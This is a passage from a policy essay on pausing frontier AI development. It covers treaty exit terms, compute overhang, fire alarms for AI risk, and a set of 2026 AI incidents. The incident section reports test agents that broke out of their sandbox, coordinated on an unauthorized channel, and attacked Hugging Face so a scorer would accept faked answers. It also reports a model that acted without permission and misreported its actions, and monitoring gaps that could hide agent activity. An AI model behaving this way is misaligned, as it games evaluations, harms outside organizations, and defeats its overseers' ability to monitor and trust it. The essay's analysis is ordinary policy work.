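Both plans need a way to decide when to relax the limits. Finke examined eight treaties or groups of treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with a test for when the whole agreement should end. Most of their exit terms cover members that want to leave early.

His analysis assumes that China and the members of NATO agree to cap the computing power used for training and then raise the cap in steps. He thinks a good condition for raising it should, in order of importance, track the real danger, leave states enough freedom that they don't break the agreement, be easy to verify, and have worked before. None of the options he considers does well on all four.

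The simplest option is a fixed term, after which the members vote on an extension. Nobody can dispute whether the date has arrived. But the date has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe, and if companies expect the vote to fail, they will spend the last year ordering chips and preparing to race. Opponents also know when to lobby. The Washington treaty ran until the end of 1936 at the earliest, and members had to give two years' notice to end it. Japan gave notice on December 29, 1934, just in time to end it on the earliest possible date.

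A panel of experts could instead decide when development is safe. The members might ask it, for example, whether ending the limits would raise the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years. Governments would then have to accept the panel's judgment even if they cared more about unemployment, or were more or less cautious than the experts. Narrower technical tests would leave less room for such arguments:

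- Researchers could prove mathematically that a system meets safety requirements.
- They could explain everything a model does in terms of concepts that people can understand.
- Paid testers could try to make a model produce harmful output and fail.

The last test is the closest to current practice, but Finke's example shows that passing it can be misleading. Testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking one protected system, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

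Finally, many treaties let a member leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. This reassures governments that they aren't signing away their security, but each member decides for itself which events qualify. The United States used such a clause to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though the United States still does not accept that withdrawal. Even without such a clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to withdraw after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, and Finke thinks a non-member close to overtaking the members might qualify.

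He recommends combining a five-year term with conditions for relaxing the limits, which a new organization would propose during that time. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the members could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member could withdraw because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

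The four-month notice period is based on how fast someone can build a data center. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a site for them. Members should be free to resume before the site is ready. He takes the limit to be roughly what one American data center contributes to a frontier training run. Developers plan to build sites of that size in 12 months at the fastest, but the quickest frontier project so far took about four, so he chose four. Most notice periods are longer; in a study of 86 international agreements, 28 percent had periods of four months or less.

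With a lower limit, the same reasoning suggests a notice period of only weeks. Two thousand H100s could exceed Scher and colleagues' limit in about 12 days, and an existing data center could house them without construction. A pause that members can leave within weeks offers little security to anyone. It would be safer to keep chips away from non-members, and Finke himself would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

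Disagreement among members is the bigger problem for a decades-long pause. Under Finke's terms, a government that wanted to race could block agreement on the conditions and then refuse the extension. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the halt instead continues by default until the council changes it.

### Would AI leap forward when the limits ended?

How a pause ends matters partly because unused chips and ideas accumulate during it, creating what is called an overhang. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would grow about 120-fold over a five-year pause. A developer with the same share of the world's chips as OpenAI used to train Astra could then repeat that run in about a day.

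A hardwired pause should leave a much smaller overhang of chips. But if the efficiency of algorithms tripled every two years instead of every year, a given amount of computing would still do about 240 times as much after ten years. If a research ban cut progress to a tenth of the original rate, the gain over those ten years would be only about threefold.

Other technologies give mixed evidence on whether such jumps happen. Battleships are a good example of a jump. The Washington treaty stopped most battleship construction, but engines, steel and aircraft kept improving for other purposes. American battleships completed around the time of the treaty could reach about 21 knots, while those launched in the Second World War could reach up to 33. Navies had also put more effort into aircraft carriers, which soon made battleships obsolete.

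Nuclear power is evidence that an industry can lose the ability to build quickly during a long pause. American companies started almost no new reactors for about three decades after the late 1970s. When they built two more in Georgia, the project finished seven years late and cost more than twice its original budget, because many of the experienced workers and suppliers had gone. Similarly, Apollo took eight years to put people on the Moon, and NASA has not managed to return any faster despite half a century of better computers.

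These cases seem to differ in whether other industries keep improving what the paused technology needs. AI looks more like battleships, since customers would keep paying for faster inference chips and better software. It would also face some of the reactor problem, because the teams who know how to run a huge training job would break up and their knowledge would quickly go out of date. That would slow a restart by months or perhaps a few years, which is useful but unlikely to offset a hundredfold increase in computing.

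Overhang is much more dangerous if the agreement collapses than if governments end it on purpose. Governments planning an exit could raise the limit gradually and stop if something went wrong, as Finke suggests, whereas in a collapse every developer would use everything it had at once.

### A temporary pause that never ends

AI researcher Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who helped write MIRI's draft) argued in 2023 that fear of overhang could turn a temporary pause into an indefinite one. The longer a pause lasts, the larger the jump in AI capabilities people expect when it ends, so ending it seems more dangerous. Officials then extend the pause, which makes the expected jump larger still.

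The whaling moratorium shows that a temporary measure can last far longer than planned, and for reasons other than the original ones. When the International Whaling Commission adopted it in 1982, members agreed to review it by 1990 on the basis of scientific advice. In the early 1990s the commission's scientists produced a method for setting safe catches, and the commission accepted it in principle. It still has not lifted the ban, since many members had come to oppose whaling altogether. Japan eventually gave up on changing their minds and left the commission. An expert panel on AI could run into the same problem if some governments or voters wanted the pause for reasons that no safety research could address.

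Pauses with a narrow purpose have ended more cleanly. Biologists stopped some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and resumed under safety rules within about two years. In 2014, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the restriction in 2017 after writing a review process. Both pauses were short, and the scientists knew roughly what they had to produce before they could start again. Nobody can yet tell AI researchers what they would have to produce before ending a pause.

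People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would accept an indefinite pause as the lesser evil. Alexander shares much of their fear but still regards stopping technological progress as historically one of the worst bets a society can make. He worries that stopping too much progress leaves civilizations pessimistic, paranoid and convinced that one person's gain must be another's loss.

Barnett's feedback loop is plausible, but it needs governments to keep resisting the money and military advantage that AI offers, and the arms treaties suggest that they usually don't. The whaling ban has lasted partly because most members lose almost nothing by keeping it. A pause in AI seems more likely to end too soon than too late. The exception would be a hardwired pause that had lasted long enough for the training industry and its lobbyists to disappear.

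### Early signs of failure

New START broke down in stages over six years. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. In The Week's *What happens now that the US-Russia nuclear treaty is expiring?* the Norwegian defense scholar Katarzyna Zysk says that the ceiling on warheads disappeared along with the regular notifications, data and site visits that had made each side more predictable to the other.

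A failing AI pause would probably give similar warnings:

- Members hand in their chip declarations late, or leave things out. Under the Paris climate agreement, only 57 of 194 members had submitted their new plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline.
- A government postpones inspections for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, and then finds new reasons.
- Countries stockpile memory and unfinished processors, or build large data centers with no obvious customers for inference.
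- Companies rehire training specialists in the year before a renewal vote.
- Talks on renewal have not started a year before the deadline.
- Leaders stop complaining about particular violations and begin to call the limits themselves unfair, as Japan did before it left the Washington treaty.

Inspectors can investigate a missing declaration or an unexplained stockpile. A member's complaint that the agreement is unfair is harder to deal with, because the other members can answer it only by changing the terms.

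## What makes an event work as a fire alarm

Neither Washington nor Beijing currently wants a decades-long pause, so something would have to change their minds. Many supporters of a pause hope for an event so alarming that governments feel able to act. People often call such an event a fire alarm, a term from a 2017 essay in which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI would never have one.

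### The smoke-filled room

His argument starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked people to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. They then released white smoke through a vent in the wall and watched through a one-way mirror, according to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico.

| Who was in the room | How often anyone reported the smoke |
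|---|---|
| One participant alone | 75 percent |
| Three participants | 38 percent (three of eight groups) |
| One participant with actors who ignored the smoke | 10 percent (one of ten participants) |

If three people each had an independent 75 percent chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would report it 98 percent of the time. The groups in the experiment reported it far less often than people who were alone. In the psychologists' account, quoted in Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*, the nine participants who stayed with the actors for the full six minutes coughed, rubbed their eyes and opened the window, but did not report the smoke. The samples are small, though Yudkowsky says the replications he has read found similarly obvious effects.

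One explanation, from Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Bystander Apathy*, is that each person in a group hopes someone else will act first. His 2017 essay emphasizes that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone tries to appear calm while checking how the others react. They all see calm faces and conclude that nothing is wrong.

A fire alarm breaks the deadlock by creating common knowledge, so everyone knows about the alarm, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. Yudkowsky points out that most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door. If people stay when they see the smoke but leave when they hear the alarm, they probably stayed for fear of looking foolish.

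The same thing could happen in a legislature. Suppose 60 of 100 senators privately favor a pause, but each will say so only if confident that at least 50 others will too. If they don't know one another's views, all 60 stay silent. A fire alarm could produce a public majority without changing any senator's opinion of AI.

Common knowledge also matters between rival countries. In the two-country example, even a frightened government should pause only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to pause too. A secret intelligence report might frighten Washington, but it would give Washington no reason to think Beijing was frightened too, as a disaster that both governments watched would.

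### Why Yudkowsky expected no alarm for AI

Experts often fail to foresee breakthroughs, even their own. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he produced one three years later. Most people know less than the leading researchers, so they would get even less warning.

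AI researchers also tend to judge how far away advanced AI is by how hard their work feels. But Yudkowsky argued that their work will always feel hard, because companies pay them to do what is barely possible with the latest tools. A few years later, a student with better tools can do the same thing in a week.

Surveys of researchers are not a reliable alarm either. In a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and others, 352 AI researchers gave very different answers depending on the question. Those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50 percent chance of it happening within 44 years, while those asked when machines could do every occupation gave the same chance within 121 years. The second group had first answered questions about particular occupations, which may explain part of the gap, but answers that vary this much are a poor basis for an alarm.

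Finally, people can explain away any milestone. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but the win partly showed that chess was easier for computers than people had thought. Yudkowsky expected every later sign to be just as open to dispute. He also doubted that institutions that had ignored the early signs would respond well to a later one.

### Grace's reply, and what has happened since

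In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) agrees with Yudkowsky that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to react to danger, but she thinks he overrates alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the people sitting with actors stay in the room even when an alarm rings. When people do leave, it may be because the noise is unbearable, someone in authority orders them out, or the alarm gives them an excuse that doesn't depend on their own judgment.

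Societies also respond to dangers without an alarm. Grace's examples include the ozone layer, recombinant DNA and Covid, where concern grew through evidence, argument and a few people who risked looking foolish early. She also points out that people build fire alarms. Someone decides in advance how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should do when it rings. Governments could likewise decide in advance which signs of danger from AI should trigger a response, and what that response should be.

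Concern about AI has so far spread the way Grace described, without any single event causing it. In 2023 the leading AI companies kept training models despite an open letter calling for a six-month pause. In 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed a letter about being able to slow down. Worrying about AI is no longer embarrassing, even at the companies that build it.

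Yudkowsky has been right that no milestone would settle the argument. In his essay, he imagined future skeptics pointing out that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation. Chatbots have since become good at conversation, and Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but experts still disagree about what is coming. For example, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports that Anthropic's tests suggest its Mythos models put AI on a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

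Companies whose leaders openly discuss the danger keep training because of competition, not embarrassment. An event that leads to a pause would therefore also have to change what each company expects its rivals to do.

### Fire alarms and warning shots

*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes fire alarms from warning shots, which people often confuse. A fire alarm, in Yudkowsky's sense, signals that very capable AI may be close, and it typically involves no damage. A warning shot is a harmful event, such as an AI system attacking a company, that people survive and that reveals a larger danger.

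An event can be a warning shot without being a fire alarm, or the reverse. Grace suggests that a public warning from Stephen Hawking is more like a fire alarm than Google DeepMind's AlphaGo winning at the board game Go was, because a famous person takes responsibility for judging the danger. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a warning shot, but no government halted frontier training in response. A warning shot can even make people feel safer if the company fixes the fault and everyone assumes the larger problem is gone too.

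### When a crisis changes the law

The political scientist John Kingdon described in 1984 how new policies get adopted. Problems attract attention, specialists develop proposals, and elections and public moods change, all largely independently. Occasionally a problem, a proposal and a favorable political mood coincide, opening what Kingdon called a policy window, which usually closes soon. Advocates rarely have time to invent a solution while the window is open, so they propose one they already had.

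Thomas Birkland later studied "focusing events", which are sudden, rare, harmful events that the public and officials learn about at roughly the same time. He found that such events matter more when organized specialists are ready to use them. Earthquake scientists and engineers, for example, had pressed for particular policies in a way that nobody did for hurricanes.

Four well-known cases show how much the result can vary.

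| Event | Cause | Remedy at hand | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans | A poisonous solvent | A drug safety bill, in Congress since 1933 | Congress passed a law within a year |
| In 1945 an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima | Obvious to everyone | An American plan for international control, in 1946 | The Soviet Union rejected it and tested a bomb in 1949 |
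| In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska | One ship hitting a reef | Oil spill bills that Congress had debated for over a decade | A law took about 17 months |
| In 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School | Disputed; he used guns his mother had bought legally | Wider background checks on gun buyers | A Senate bill failed after four months |

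The 1938 drug law is the most encouraging precedent for AI regulation. It required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, much as several AI bills would for new models. Its sponsors had spent years on the bill and needed only a reason for Congress to pass it.

Hiroshima is a closer parallel to an international AI pause, and a much less encouraging one. Nobody doubted the harm or its cause, and within a year the United States had a plan for international control of atomic energy. But although both the United States and the Soviet Union were alarmed, they couldn't agree on who should take the first risk. Washington wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs, while Moscow wanted it to give them up first.

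Together with the smoke experiment, these cases suggest five questions to ask about any event that might bring about a pause:

- **Is the harm visible?** Legislators respond more readily to deaths or losses they can describe to voters than to a laboratory test.
- **Is AI clearly to blame?** If a criminal used an AI system to cause a blackout, people could blame the criminal, the power company or the model.
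- **Do experts agree on what it means?** Officials who hear opposite interpretations from two famous scientists have an excuse to wait.
- **Is there a remedy at hand?** It has to address the event that people are upset about. Background checks would not have stopped the purchase of the guns used at Sandy Hook.
- **Will attention last?** It has to survive until the law passes, and for a pause it also has to survive the negotiations with China.

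An event doesn't have to pass every test. Governments agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals even though hardly anyone could identify a victim, because most scientists agreed and manufacturers had substitutes. But an event that does poorly on one test has to make up for it on others, and it has to do better overall to bring about an international pause than a domestic law.

An event that prompts action can also lead to bad policy. IFP worries that if serious harm appears before officials have a plan, public pressure will produce a crude measure such as a broad ban on new data centers. Some supporters of a pause would welcome such a ban. But a ban in one country could move construction abroad, and all existing chips could still be used to train models.

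### Support without priority

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI development. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules.

That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which organized the statement against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Five percent supported fast, unregulated development.

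These results show less support for a long pause than they appear to. The institute campaigns on the issue, and its 64 percent figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe. Gallup asked about slowing down, not stopping. Neither organization asked whether people would accept a ten-year halt, foreign inspectors in American data centers or a fall in their retirement savings. Both polls also predate the incidents of 2026, which may have increased support.

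AI ranks much lower when people choose their own priorities. Every month Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, without offering a list. In 2025 their answers were mostly about the economy, immigration and the government itself, and hardly anyone mentioned AI. A politician is unlikely to lose many votes by ignoring a concern that most voters share but few rank highly.

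After the Sandy Hook shooting, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, yet the Senate bill received 54 votes and needed 60. Voters who opposed gun control were more likely than those who supported it to decide their vote on that issue alone. A pause would face a similar problem, since AI companies and their investors would care intensely about stopping it.

Campaigners have not yet made AI a high priority for voters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests about future superintelligence "can only rally so many people", especially when their demands are hedged, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does. To work as a fire alarm, an event would have to make AI a higher priority for voters, which is harder than getting them to agree with a poll question.

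### Preparing before the alarm

If opportunities to act arise suddenly and pass quickly, the useful work happens beforehand. Scher and colleagues want their agreement ready for when leaders are "mobilized to address the situation". Four kinds of preparation are under way or have been proposed.

Employees of the leading AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter on July 28, 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack became public. As Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build these tools. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

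The letter makes it easier for others at these companies to speak, because they can now see who agrees. But it does not call for any company to slow down now or specify what should trigger a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The signatories could therefore stop agreeing as soon as someone proposed a date for a slowdown.

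To make "pacing" more definite, IFP suggests that the government set danger thresholds for automated AI research in advance. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to safety research or to serving customers. IFP says AI might still improve much faster under this plan than it does today, so an alarm that triggered the plan would not necessarily bring about a pause.

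**A staged agreement.** Scher and colleagues propose a full treaty and sketch how the United States and China might build up to it. In the first stage, the two presidents would issue a joint declaration renouncing certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Their governments would begin tracking chips and researching verification. In the second stage, each government would confidentially disclose its most consequential AI systems and its data centers once a year, and would notify the other before large training runs.

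The two governments are setting up an incident channel that resembles part of the second stage, but they have not made the joint declaration that belongs to the first. Scher and colleagues present the sequence as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. It has no deadlines, and it could easily stall once leaders had a hotline and a declaration to show voters. If an alarm came at that point, officials could call each other but would still have no way to verify a pause.

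If researchers start work on verification only after the alarm, they might finish after most people have lost interest. *AI 2040* allows one to two years to get a verification system ready. The domestic laws in the table took up to 17 months to pass, and the gun bill failed after four months.

Barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, and IFP calls that count optimistic. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to lead a consortium with industry. One of the consortium's projects would be a contest in which teams make mock agreements about how to use small clusters of chips, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching another team cheating. IFP also wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year for all its work. That is about what Anthropic spent every two and a half days in the first half of 2026 on computing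 for training, research and internal use.

This preparation could fail because Congress does not pay for it, or because China does not trust equipment that Americans designed.

Forethought comes closest to proposing the kind of alarm Grace describes. In an exploratory note, it proposes that the United States commit now to a one-month pause in frontier development when AI is about to accelerate technological progress dramatically. A panel of experts would use technical and economic measures to decide when that threshold had been crossed. During the month, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties on AI and on other issues the acceleration would soon raise, such as new weapons and claims on resources in space. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

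The declaration would turn a gradual change into a single public event, which Yudkowsky thought AI would never produce. It would also make caution less embarrassing, because officials would be following a plan others had written years before. Forethought suggests that AI researchers could add pressure by agreeing to stop work if the government broke its promise.

The panel would have the same disputable evidence as everyone else, including conflicting results like those from Anthropic's and Epoch AI's tests. If it declared too early and nothing happened, people would take its next declaration less seriously, but if it waited for agreement, the acceleration might be well under way before the convention met. Forethought concedes that the plan would not work if AI took off within days or weeks, or if the leading country were less than a month or so ahead.

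The president could also refuse to carry out a predecessor's promise. Congress could require the pause by law, but it would have to do so before the alarm, when few voters rank AI among their main concerns.

Finally, a month is very short for a treaty. The United States and Russia took about a year to negotiate New START, even with decades of earlier agreements to build on. Forethought expects governments to do much of the drafting in advance and thinks the convention could extend the pause. But under its plan, development resumes after a month unless governments agree to an extension, so anyone who wanted to race could end the pause by stalling the talks.

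## Serious AI incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Other developers then disclosed that their models had also broken into outside systems. In November, a run of network failures grounded flights and delayed bank payments across the United States, although nobody has shown that AI caused them. These events are the closest thing so far to a real test of whether an AI incident could make governments stop frontier development, and by early December no government had stopped it.

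### What the agents did

The attack on Hugging Face peaked between July 11 and 13. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found out on July 20 that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

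OpenAI asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorized channel, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were taking a very hard cybersecurity exam and had already found a way to fake the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could get it to accept the fakes.

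The damage was small. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). That is a trivial sum for a leading developer.

The attack on Hugging Face was unusually large, but the problem was common. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also breached outside organizations during tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) covers four such cases involving Anthropic's models. An OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government portal, which The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* describes as the country's health system database. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after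 security overhaul* (2026).

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped or delayed several kinds of work over the next ten weeks.

| What OpenAI held back | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on new models meant for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 | Resumed under stricter controls |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Restarted |
| Parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra | From August 7 | Released September 3 |
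| Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Announced September 25 | Training resumed October 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28 | OpenAI canceled the planned October release |

The attack was only one reason for the August pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cited early evidence that Astra, which played no part in the attack, might be able to find and exploit unknown security flaws without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

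The slowdown was brief. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the release of Astra 45 days after OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The longest training delay in the table ended less than six weeks after that discovery.

OpenAI's monitoring had improved by September 20, when an agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Although this was faster than in July, when OpenAI had needed a week, the company still paused work on its most capable models while it tightened security.

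Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra was more expensive, because OpenAI had planned to sell it. In tests, the model sometimes acted without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. But OpenAI resumed training other models within days.

No outsider had to agree that it was safe to resume. In October METR and Redwood described several more weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

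### The response in Washington

Before the attack, the federal government mostly wanted early access to powerful models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes a June order that encouraged developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators access to these models 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts.

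In September, members of Congress called for much more, without result. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three Senate proposals (a "kill switch" bill, a safety bill from Josh Hawley, and Bernie Sanders' ban on superintelligence) and reported that none had a timetable for a vote. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had pressed their leaders for a vote.

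On September 29 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promised four things:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems;
- an internal team to check that those controls work;
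- an independent outside auditor;
- a committee of independent board members to see that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. The accord also does not require any company to stop training.

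The accord has since become somewhat more definite. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, had adopted its charter. The task force told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On December 3 it met the signatories and set the first deadlines. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027.

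By early December, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI in response to the incidents, but the proposals had become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to a pause. It would allow CAISI, the government's AI testing body, to limit how fast a company's models improve or the resources that go into developing them. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

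There was no treaty either, only September's agreement with China to set up an incident channel.

### The November outages

The outages affected far more people than the agents had. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* lists a Microsoft failure on November 11, a nationwide halt to departing flights on November 13, delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on November 16, and problems at Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency on November 17. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Guardian, reports that airlines canceled more than 18,000 flights and that some people panic-bought generators and emergency supplies.

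The outages had different, mostly routine known causes: a failed router in Arkansas, a hidden defect in a Microsoft network fix, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase, and a faulty Apple update. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said there had been no cyberattack. Someone broke into an unclassified CIA system that month, but officials have not linked the breach to the outages.

Not everyone is satisfied that the outages were a coincidence. TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) cites an analysis in which the AI researcher Rohit Krishnan found that this was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013. Herbert Lin of Stanford University told the Los Angeles Times (*‘It’s not fine’*, 2026) that a common agent behind all six failures seemed very unlikely, but that nobody could rule it out.

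AI may have contributed indirectly. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that AI now finds security flaws in so many systems at once that companies have to patch them in a hurry, which strains the systems. This is plausible, and Clayton also connected the outages to patching and upgrades. But it doesn't explain a broken router, and nobody has published evidence that AI-driven patching caused any particular outage. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, similarly concluded that the outages were probably unconnected but that the weaknesses behind them might be related.

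### How the events did on the five tests

The five questions about what makes an event effective help explain why the response stopped where it did.

| Test | Agent incidents | November outages |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Weak: no known deaths, and little disruption to the public | Strong: canceled flights and delayed payments |
| AI clearly to blame | Strong: OpenAI accepted responsibility | Weak: officials blame unrelated faults |
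| Expert agreement | Good on what happened, poor on what to do | Good that this was no coordinated attack, poor on AI's indirect role |
| Remedy at hand | Strong for companies, weak for governments | Better equipment and more careful patching, not a pause |
| Lasting attention | Fairly strong after five months | Too early to tell |

Most people never noticed the harm that the agents clearly caused, and the millions of people whose lives the outages disrupted had no clear reason to blame AI.

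Experts also received conflicting evidence about whether OpenAI had solved the problem. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test based on the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, tried to break into forbidden systems in 56 percent of the trials, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. But the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out a different kind of unauthorized attack in simulations. Officials could cite OpenAI's result to justify waiting or the institute's to justify acting.

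Public attention to AI has lasted longer than might have been expected. AI barely featured in Gallup's 2025 surveys of the most important problem facing the US, but more than half of voters in a November 2026 NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A poll that Transformer published in December found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown.

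These polls cannot show how much the incidents changed opinion, because their questions differed. Gallup's was open-ended, while NBC asked about AI directly and combined it with data centers, which many people oppose because of electricity prices or noise. Most Americans already accepted slower development in 2025, so the incidents, if they had any effect, probably made AI matter more to people who already had doubts about it.

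### Why there was no government halt

OpenAI's pauses were short because the problem they targeted could be addressed quickly. Agents had reached the internet when they should not have, so OpenAI paused, blocked their access, improved its monitoring and resumed. The attack did not prove that the problem would take ten years to fix. People who expect alignment to take decades saw the attack as a symptom of a deeper problem, but an executive or a senator could reasonably see it as a security failure with a known remedy.

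The companies' quick response probably also took pressure off the government. OpenAI told the White House about Astra's delay before anyone had ordered one, and officials could point to a developer that was already dealing with the danger.

Trump did not want a halt in any case. He wants to stay ahead of China and sees the industry as driving the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). At the signing of the accord he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." The attack did not weaken that belief, because it gave him no reason to think China would stop too.

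The new Congress will find it hard to override a veto by Trump. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. An override takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so it would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor so far, and the other two bills have none.

### What other disasters changed

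Supporters of a pause sometimes point to nuclear power as a technology that accidents stopped. The table compares the two best-known reactor accidents with the sinking of the Titanic, which led to a lasting international rule.

| Disaster | Deaths | What followed | How widely it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | None proven | Regulators issued no operating licenses for about a year and then tightened the rules | United States |
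| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | About 30 within months; perhaps 4,000 later from cancer among the people most exposed | Italy closed all its reactors by 1990; governments agreed on a treaty to report nuclear accidents | The closures were national; the treaty is international |
| Titanic, North Atlantic, 1912 | About 1,500 | A 1914 convention required lifeboat space for everyone on board and a constant radio watch | 13 countries at first; later versions cover nearly all merchant shipping |

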